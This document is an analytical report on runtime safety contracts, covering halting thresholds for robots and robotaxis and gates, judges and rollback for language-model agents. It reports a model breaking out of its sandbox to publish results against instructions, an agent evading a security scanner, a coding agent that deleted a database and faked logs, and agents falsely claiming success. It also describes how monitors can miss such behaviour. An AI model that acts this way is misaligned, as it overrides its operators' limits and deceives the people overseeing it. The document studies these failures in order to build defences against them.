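### A threshold derived from costs

Let p be the chance of harm if the policy continues and q the chance of harm under the fallback, both over the same period, such as the rest of a trip. Let H be the cost of the harm and K the cost of the stop itself, including lost work and the investigation. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H, and halting has an expected cost of q × H + K. Halting is cheaper when

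p > q + K/H.

Suppose a collision in the warehouse costs $100,000 and a halt costs $200, so K/H is 0.2%. If the fallback leads to a collision 0.1% of the time, the monitor should halt the policy once p exceeds 0.3%. Choosing a ratio of 0.2% means accepting up to 500 unnecessary stops to prevent one collision.

The risk threshold for halting a policy rises when stopping is itself dangerous. If a car that stops in a fast traffic lane has a 2% chance of being hit, the threshold becomes 2.2%, and a policy with a 1% risk should keep driving. For a drone that falls when it loses power, the chance that stopping causes a crash is close to 100%, so no alarm could justify cutting the power. A safer fallback lowers the threshold, so the monitor can halt the policy earlier.

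A monitor seldom measures p directly, but engineers can estimate it from the alarm's record. In the earlier example with one dangerous episode in 1,000, about 8.7% of alarms were true. That is far above 0.3%, so the vehicle should halt even though most alarms are false. If the fallback caused harm 10% of the time, the same alarm would not justify a halt.

### Availability and missed danger

Availability is the share of time the policy is allowed to run. It depends on how often halts happen and how long each one lasts. Suppose a false alarm stops a vehicle once every 25 eight-hour shifts of work. If a supervisor can clear it in two hours, availability is 99%. If engineers need five shifts to investigate, availability is 83%.

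Disabling a system can also reduce safety, because people may do its work in a more dangerous way. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claimed at a city hearing in March 2026 that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. If that figure is right and human drivers take over the cancelled trips, the risk of such a crash on those trips is about eight times as high.

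Tightening a threshold catches more dangers, but it also sends more safe episodes to the fallback. The table compares two monitors over 100,000 episodes, 100 of them dangerous. The monitor from that example catches 95% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe episodes, while a stricter one catches 99% and raises a false alarm in 10%. The comparison assumes that every missed danger causes harm and that the fallback causes harm in 0.1% of halts.

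| | Original monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 5 | 1 |
| Halts | 1,094 | 10,089 |
| Harm caused by the fallback | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| Total harm | 6.1 | 11.1 |

The stricter monitor catches four more dangers and causes nine more accidents. It would be better only if the fallback caused harm in fewer than about 0.044% of halts. Tightening all four conditions of the contract at once makes this worse, because each adds its own false halts.

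### A downtime budget in the contract

A contract can limit disruption directly. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, applies such a contract to five software agents that defend a simulated company network against an intruder for 500 steps. One of their remedies is to wipe and restore a computer, which can remove the intruder but, like a halt, interrupts service by taking the computer offline.

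Silva's contract allows at most 50 restorations per episode, 10 restorations without a visible sign of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. An episode breaks the contract if it exceeds any of these limits. Every learning method without such limits exceeded the downtime limit of 50 restorations in every episode, averaging 311 to 430.

To train agents to stay within the budgets, Silva penalizes them for each kind of disruption. The penalty rises after a batch of episodes that exceeded the budget on average and falls after one that stayed under. A separate rule blocks further restorations once the budget is used up. Together, these measures cut one type of learner's average number of restorations from 355.4 to 15.5, and the share of episodes over budget from 100% to 0.3%. A more elaborate version averaged 48.2 restorations, so close to the limit that it went over in 13.8% of episodes.

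The budget counts restorations, not minutes of lost service. Silva chose the limits to stress the simulated system, so real organisations would have to set their own.

A halting contract can use a downtime budget, but running out of budget shouldn't prevent further halts. If a monitor has used up its halts for the month and the vehicle is heading for a shelf, the monitor still has to halt the policy. An exhausted budget should instead require engineers to find out why the policy keeps stopping.

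### Sensors shared by the policy and the monitor

A monitor that relies on the policy's sensors tends to miss the same dangers as the policy. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a filter to a learned driving policy and replaces any action whose estimated danger is too high. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.22% to 0.69%. But the filter works from the same observed state as the policy, and its guarantee requires an accurate estimate of danger. If a sensor fails to register a parked lorry, the policy may propose driving on, and the filter will rate that action as safe.

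A shared model can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of paired language-model agents. Giving the monitor its own sensor removes the shared fault but adds that sensor's false alarms.

### Switching back and forth

The warehouse contract's warnings can switch on and off repeatedly, though its halt can't because it is latched. When the warning at a margin of 1 metre slows the vehicle down, the halting distance shrinks by 1.05 metres and the margin immediately rises to 2.05 metres. If the warning ends as soon as the margin is back above 1 metre, the vehicle speeds up, the margin drops again, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the warning must stay on until the margin at low speed is well above 2.05 metres, say 2.5 metres.

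Silva's limit on firewall changes addresses a similar problem. An agent that keeps blocking and reopening the same connection disrupts the network even if each command looks reasonable. Real companies require approval for such changes. Repeated manual resets are a slower form of chattering. If a supervisor restores the same policy every morning and the monitor halts it every afternoon, the contract should require a different person to investigate.

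### Alarms that people switch off

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported 98 incidents involving medical alarms over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Contributing factors included alarms that staff had wrongly turned off.

Designers can also suppress a safety system's response. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to delay its planned braking by one second after detecting an emergency. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which left 0.2 seconds for braking.

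Muting a monitor can cancel out the benefit of a strict threshold. If operators mute the stricter monitor in the table a quarter of the time, it catches only about 74% of dangers, fewer than the original monitor catches when left on. Since the contract already treats a missing reading as a failed condition, muting the monitor should halt the policy. That rule gives operators a reason to report false alarms to the engineers, who can fix the cause.

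### Policies that depend on their safeguard

A policy that trains with a safeguard may never learn to be safe without it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies under various arrangements and tested them with the safeguard on and off. In one task, a simulated spacecraft had to dock with another, and the safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the two got closer.

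The table shows the success rates of policies trained with one type of safeguard, which hands control to a backup controller. In the penalised versions, the policy lost a little reward each time the safeguard intervened.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with safeguard | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
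| Three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty removed the dependence on the safeguard in three dimensions but not in two. On an easier task, balancing a pendulum, policies succeeded every time with or without the safeguard. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence forms "sometimes" and partly by chance. Policies trained without a safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking the safety limits, were consistently among the best when tested without one.

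A failure rate measured with a safeguard switched on therefore describes the policy and the safeguard together. If a speed filter was active during the warehouse vehicle's 5,000 runs, that record no longer applies once the filter fails. Engineers should test the policy with and without the safeguard, using simulation where real tests would be dangerous. A policy probably learns to depend less on a halt that ends the run than on a filter that lets it continue, because a halted policy gets no reward for finishing the task, but the experiments did not test this.

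### Halts provoked by outsiders

Anyone who can make a condition fail can stop the machine. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by triggering the cars' safety responses. A low false-alarm rate in ordinary operation does not protect against this, because whoever provokes the halts chooses when and how often they happen.

A less sensitive threshold would make halts harder to provoke, but the monitor would also miss more real dangers. Engineers can instead protect the signals the monitor relies on and compare them with an independent sensor. They can also limit the disruption from a provoked halt by adding a fallback that moves the machine out of the way and having staff ready to inspect and restart it quickly. In a design like Silva's, an intruder could provoke enough restorations to use up the downtime budget, leaving the defenders unable to restore anything.

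### When a whole fleet stops

Suppose a warehouse has 100 vehicles, and each has a 1% chance of a false halt during a shift. If the halts are independent, an average of one vehicle stops per shift, and the chance that ten or more stop is less than one in ten million. If every false halt has a shared cause, such as a faulty map update, the average is still one vehicle per shift, but all 100 stop together in an average of one shift out of 100. A supervisor who needs ten minutes to restore each vehicle would need almost 17 hours to restore them all. The false-alarm rate for a single vehicle is the same in both cases, so a contract for a fleet also needs a limit on simultaneous halts.

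Waymo's fleet had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

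*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News) reports that city officials cited company data showing Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the outage; The Voice of San Francisco puts the exact number at 1,593. Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Emergency staff called its hotline 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

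The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), and resumed it the next day.

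Each car could continue as soon as someone answered its request, so these stops weren't halts in the strict sense. But they show how quickly a problem that affects many cars at once can overwhelm a human fallback. Suppose 70 assistants each answer one request a minute. Cars hardly wait at 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

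The event that stops the robotaxis can also cut their connection to the assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

For one car, waiting at a junction for confirmation may be the safest choice. Hundreds of cars waiting can block an ambulance's route, so the fallback's risk q rises with the number of cars that have already stopped. A threshold calculated for a single car is then too low. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a similar problem in telephone networks, where automated decisions that are acceptable individually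 can conflict through shared resources. It proposes recording the assumptions behind each decision and monitoring them during operation. A fleet operator could use such a record to recognise hundreds of stops as one event.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but it also removes some human checks. A better fallback would have been for the cars to pull out of the junctions before asking for help, which would have kept those checks and made the backlog less harmful. Waymo did tell its cars to pull over and park after it suspended service, and then returned them to their depots in waves.

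Outsiders can't easily judge how well such changes work without data. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

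### Slowing down instead of stopping

Another safe response often has a lower cost than a halt. The table extends the cost rule to a vehicle that can slow down as well as halt. Its figures are illustrative, and the cost of each response is a share of the cost of a collision.

| Response | Chance of harm | Cost of the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Slow down | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
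| Halt | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Halting is much better than continuing, but slowing down is slightly better than halting. If the risk at low speed were 0.4%, halting would be best. Another graded response is to narrow the task, such as by keeping the vehicle out of an unfamiliar aisle while it works in the others.

Tomashevskiy's filter tightens its limit gradually. It divides the remaining budget for accumulated danger by the number of steps left. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it initially allows 0.1 per step. If the policy has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.04. Heavy or rapidly changing traffic lowers it further. But if the policy has used nothing after 90 steps, the same formula allows 1 per step, ten times the initial limit. A safety contract would need a fixed ceiling so that a policy isn't allowed to take a dangerous action just because it has been safe so far.

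Waymo used a graded response on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but each remaining car must still respond safely to a flooded street.

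The main argument for an absolute halt is that engineers can verify it more easily, because they need evidence for only one way of operating and one fallback. A vehicle with four permitted speeds might need a separate test record for each, for a total of 11,980 clean runs to support a 0.1% failure rate at every speed. It also has twelve possible switches between speeds, any of which could chatter or come too late. Slowing down also doesn't resolve a failed hash check, because the policy stays in control and the vehicle would still be running unapproved software.

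Graded responses therefore suit a shrinking safety margin or unfamiliar surroundings better than they suit a failed identity check. Engineers can keep the verification manageable by placing the graded steps before the halt and not relying on them in the safety argument. They then have to prove that the halt works from any permitted speed and that no graded step can delay or block it. If slowing down doesn't help, the monitor still halts the policy at the same limit it would use without the graded steps.

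## Can the same contracts govern software agents?

A software agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund, edit a database or send an email. The language model is the policy, and each tool call is an action. The ordinary software between the model and its tools, called the harness, can block a call. The basic form of the contract therefore carries over easily, but the measurements are harder to carry over.

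A monitor can watch the safety margin shrink as a vehicle gradually approaches a shelf, but an agent that has drafted an email to the wrong person can leak information with a single tool call. Researchers haven't agreed on which variables describe an agent's state or how to measure its distance from harm. Lipschitz bounds don't help either, since changing one character in a command can change which files it deletes.

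Blocking a software agent's call usually does no direct harm, whereas a drone can fall when its policy is halted. But some completed calls can't be undone, and a halt between two calls can leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund.

### Which of the four conditions carry over

Empirical safety is calculated the same way for software agents, but the length of a run matters more. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* tested ten agent configurations on 210 tasks and found that violations accumulate as tasks get longer. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of a violation is 2% for a 20-call task and 63% for a 1,000-call task. A good record on short tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe on long ones. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, notes that identical scores can rest on very different evidence,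 so engineers should keep the logs behind each score.

Coverage is harder to establish because an agent's inputs are open-ended text, some of it written by attackers. The same audit found that risks vary with the field, the type of task and the agent's role. A contract can at least block untested combinations of tool and task. A familiarity score is less useful here than in a warehouse, since a malicious email can look much like an ordinary one.

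Policy alignment carries over if the hash also covers the agent's standing instructions, its tool descriptions and the harness. Memory complicates this because an agent that keeps notes between tasks can behave differently after each note, even though its weights haven't changed.

Safety margins carry over to software agents only where a rule limits a quantity that can be counted. If an agent may transfer $500 a day and has transferred $420, its margin is $80, but a ban on sending personal data to outsiders has no such margin.

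### Preventing harm and proving completion

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the harness should enforce safety because training alone can't guarantee it. The preventive part of their contract blocks dangerous actions with permission checks, filters, monitors and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Guards and abort conditions play roughly the same role in robot task contracts. Under the evidential part, a task counts as finished only when the log contains proof that software can check without trusting the model.

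For a bug fix, the agent might be free to read files and run tests but need a person's approval to delete or publish anything. To submit the fix, it would need log entries for the changed file, the test command, the test results, and a commit that links the change to those results. Model output stating that the tests passed doesn't count as proof. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain.

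The four conditions have no direct equivalent of this second part. They can stop a policy from doing harm, but they don't check whether a refund the agent reported was paid.

Ng and colleagues support their position with a survey of 52 public incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. They classed only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, as mainly a problem with the model's goals. A second audit covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent wrongly claimed success. Looking up citations would have exposed eight, checking captured logs another eight, and running a test seven. Catching the others would have required human approval, a check of an outside system, or a screenshot.

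An evidence check can come too late to prevent harm. In one case, a coding agent deleted a database and created false logs to hide the deletion. Checking the logs could have exposed the false report, but Ng and colleagues accept that only an earlier permission check, sandbox or approval could have saved the data.

The survey shows that many known failures had a plausible technical remedy, but it can't be used to compare harnesses with training, because incidents that training prevented were never recorded. The "preventable" label is also the authors' own judgement after the fact, and they don't estimate how much legitimate work the same controls would have blocked.

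### The case for training

Training reduces the number of violations a gate has to catch. Suppose each call in a 20-call task has an independent 1% chance of being a violation, and the gate misses 5% of violations. At least one violation then gets through in about 1% of tasks. If better training cuts the violation rate to 0.1%, that share falls to about 0.1%, without the gate blocking more legitimate calls. A gate that judges meaning itself depends on training, as many guards for vehicles do.

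Ng and colleagues reply that training is a single layer of defence and that attackers know several ways around it. They accept that models and harnesses complement each other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) goes further and calls runtime enforcement a theoretical necessity. It relies on a proof about AI societies that evolve continuously without any outside correction, which doesn't describe a refund agent whose owner can retrain or replace it. The evidence supports using a harness for any agent with consequential powers, but it doesn't support cutting back on training.

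### What a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that allow or block each call before it takes effect. The running example is an assistant that must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily transfer limit, or send anything after the user revokes access.

The first theorem assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to every factual question in its rules. Under that assumption, the gate can enforce a rule without blocking any compliant sequence of calls if and only if every violation becomes certain at some particular call and the gate can identify that call from its record of earlier ones. The transfer limit and the revocation rule both meet these conditions.

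A gate can block forbidden actions, but it can't guarantee that an agent finishes what it starts. For example, it can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it has to allow or block the payment before any confirmation could arrive. If it allows the payment, it can't reverse it later, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop a sequence that would have followed the rule.

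Ray also proves that if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Such a program does exist for a simpler language that can still express spending limits, quotas and revocation rules, which is a good reason to write contracts in that language.

The rule about personal data needs a judge, usually another language model, and judges make mistakes. Ray uses conformal calibration on known violations to limit the chance that the judge misses one. The simplest version divides δ, the permitted risk of an unsafe task, equally among the task's H calls. As with other calibrated limits, this one holds only if future violations resemble the recorded ones.

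Attackers can break that assumption by altering the text the judge reads. If this raises the miss rate by up to η per call, the limit becomes δ + H × η, where H is the number of calls. With δ at 5%, η at one percentage point and 20 calls, the limit rises to 25%. In Ray's test of one such alteration, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### A gate that blocked 78% of calls

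A strict limit on how often a gate may miss malicious instructions can make it block almost everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 malicious ones. With a 5% limit, every judge blocked every instruction after calibration. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration half contained only 17 or 18 malicious instructions and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee that limit, even with a perfect judge.

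In a separate experiment, Ray ran an agent through 949 test episodes without a gate, with a light gate and with a strict one.

| | No gate | Light gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict gate resulted in 41 fewer successful attacks and about 70 fewer completed tasks. That is worthwhile if an attack does more damage than losing two tasks, as a stolen payment probably would. But if attacks were a hundred times rarer in deployment, the gate would prevent about 170 tasks from being completed for each attack it stopped. The light gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

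Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. Two agents can behave identically until their first blocked call, after which one stops and the other proposes another call that breaks the contract. Recordings made without a gate don't show this difference, so engineers have to test the agent and the gate together.

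Halting the agent at the first blocked call prevents a second attempt, but it also lets one false alarm end the whole task. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of calls and its errors are independent, this rule would halt 18% of legitimate 20-call tasks. A contract for an agent should therefore block only the individual call when a judge flags a possible violation, and halt the agent for clear violations or repeated attempts.

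### Pricing each action

An actuarial approach replaces the yes-or-no rule with a price. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, compares each action with a safe default that the contract fixes in advance, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The price, or toll, is

ρ(loss from the action) − ρ(loss from the safe default),

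where ρ converts an uncertain loss into one figure and gives extra weight to large losses. Chen's reference version is ρ(L) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γL)], and a larger γ is more cautious. If deleting a table has a 1% chance of costing $1,000 and the default costs nothing, the average loss is $10. With γ at 0.005, the toll is $181.

The harness starts with a risk budget. It executes an action only if a cautious estimate of the resulting loss fits within the remaining budget, then deducts that estimate. If, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as large as the true loss, the total loss from the executed actions stays within the original budget with at least that probability. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) implements this in a working system with seven classes of action.

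| Class of action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Reading data, adding records, small payments | the action itself, with no toll |
| Changing records | calculate the change without applying it |
| Destroying data | log the proposal |
| Large payments | draft the payment for a person to approve |
| Commitments to outsiders, including emails | refer the request to a person |

The remaining budget resembles a safety margin in that the agent loses authority as the budget approaches zero. But unlike a margin, it depends on how much the agent has already used rather than on the present danger. It is full at the start, even if the first action is the most dangerous, and it doesn't recover when a danger passes.

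A large enough budget can also allow a software agent to do harm, whereas no budget allows the warehouse vehicle to collide. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs of agents working on a database. With budgets up to 6,250 units, no run destroyed data. At 6,500, 53% did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947, close to the loss without a gate. Deleting a table used about 6,400 units, so the larger budget allowed it.

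Pricing may still ration authority better than a fixed limit. In a simulation of five customer-service cases, a fixed limit released 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by each action's importance, with an average loss of $287. The priced gate released 77% with an average loss of $147. Chen writes that reversing an outsider's obligation can't be priced at any budget, yet a budget of 1,000 units released every action in the simulation, including commitments to outsiders. A contract that uses prices therefore also needs limits that no budget can override.

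The estimates are hardest to calibrate for the rare losses that matter most. Dividing a 5% error allowance equally among 100 actions leaves 0.05% for each, and conformal calibration needs at least 1,999 comparable records to support an allowance that small. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the same measurement problem, linking an agent's behaviour to the loss figures that insurers need.

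### A refund stopped halfway

An agent might handle a $120 refund by marking the order as returned, then asking the payment provider to send the money, and then emailing the customer. If the monitor halts the agent after it sends the payment request but before a reply arrives, the provider may have paid, may have refused, or may still be processing the request.

The harness should first freeze the work by holding the email and locking the order, and ask the provider whether the refund went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that even if the provider finds no refund, the first request may still go through, so a second could pay the customer twice. Some providers accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Retrying is then safe until the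 key expires.

Once the outcome is known, the choice depends on why the monitor halted the agent. If the refund was correct and the alarm concerned something else, ordinary software can finish the job by sending a standard email, which the halted agent shouldn't write. If the agent refunded the wrong customer, the refund has to be undone or passed to a person. Undoing it requires a new transaction, which can also fail. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies an older database method called a saga, which pairs each step with an operation that reverses its effects. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some steps, such as sending an email, have no such operation.

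A database change is easy to undo if it all happens in one transaction, because the database discards unfinished transactions. But large changes often run in batches. If a halt comes after an agent has converted 4,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new format, freezing leaves the application with records in two formats. Undoing the conversion requires the old values and might erase edits customers have made since. Finishing it is reasonable if people approved the conversion script beforehand and the alarm gives no reason to doubt the script. A safer design converts a copy and switches to it at the end, so a halt before the switch leaves the original intact.

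*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by delaying irreversible steps. In its example, an agent booking a holiday makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but the harness holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is ready. If the flight fails, the harness cancels the other reservations and discards the email, although the hotel may still charge a fee. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) also holds back irreversible effects until the harness has checked the complete sequence.

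When Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, their system completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 tasks, while six other methods managed at most 7%. In a separate email test, the system held back all 500 invalid messages and released all 500 valid ones. This protection works only if engineers have correctly labelled the email tool as irreversible.

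The fallback that cleans up after a halt can be simple. In Zhu and colleagues' study of 37 simulated cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods. All four were given in advance every way the outside services might respond, information that real operators seldom have.

For an agent, the recoverable set consists of the points in a task from which the fallback can finish, undo or safely hold the work without the policy. Before each irreversible call, the harness should check that the call will leave the task at such a point. Few systems seem ready for this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

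### Pauses that people order

An automatic halt responds to conditions specified in advance, while people can also stop a system for reasons nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub. In another case, it got around a security scanner to look for other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and staff suspended access to the model.

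OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access.

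The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It published no rates for missed dangers or false alarms, and the replay covered situations already used to develop the safeguards. Letting the user resume a session is convenient, but users want their tasks finished, so they aren't independent judges of whether the agent should continue.

The next month, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced a procedure that combines automatic alarms with human decisions. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm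 is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Pausing when in doubt is the right default, but the monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect its real aims, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The procedure is also slow compared with an agent. Its two 30-minute periods total an hour, which is how long the earlier model took to find a way out of its sandbox. An agent that makes one call every ten seconds can make 360 calls in that time, so irreversible calls still need an automatic gate.
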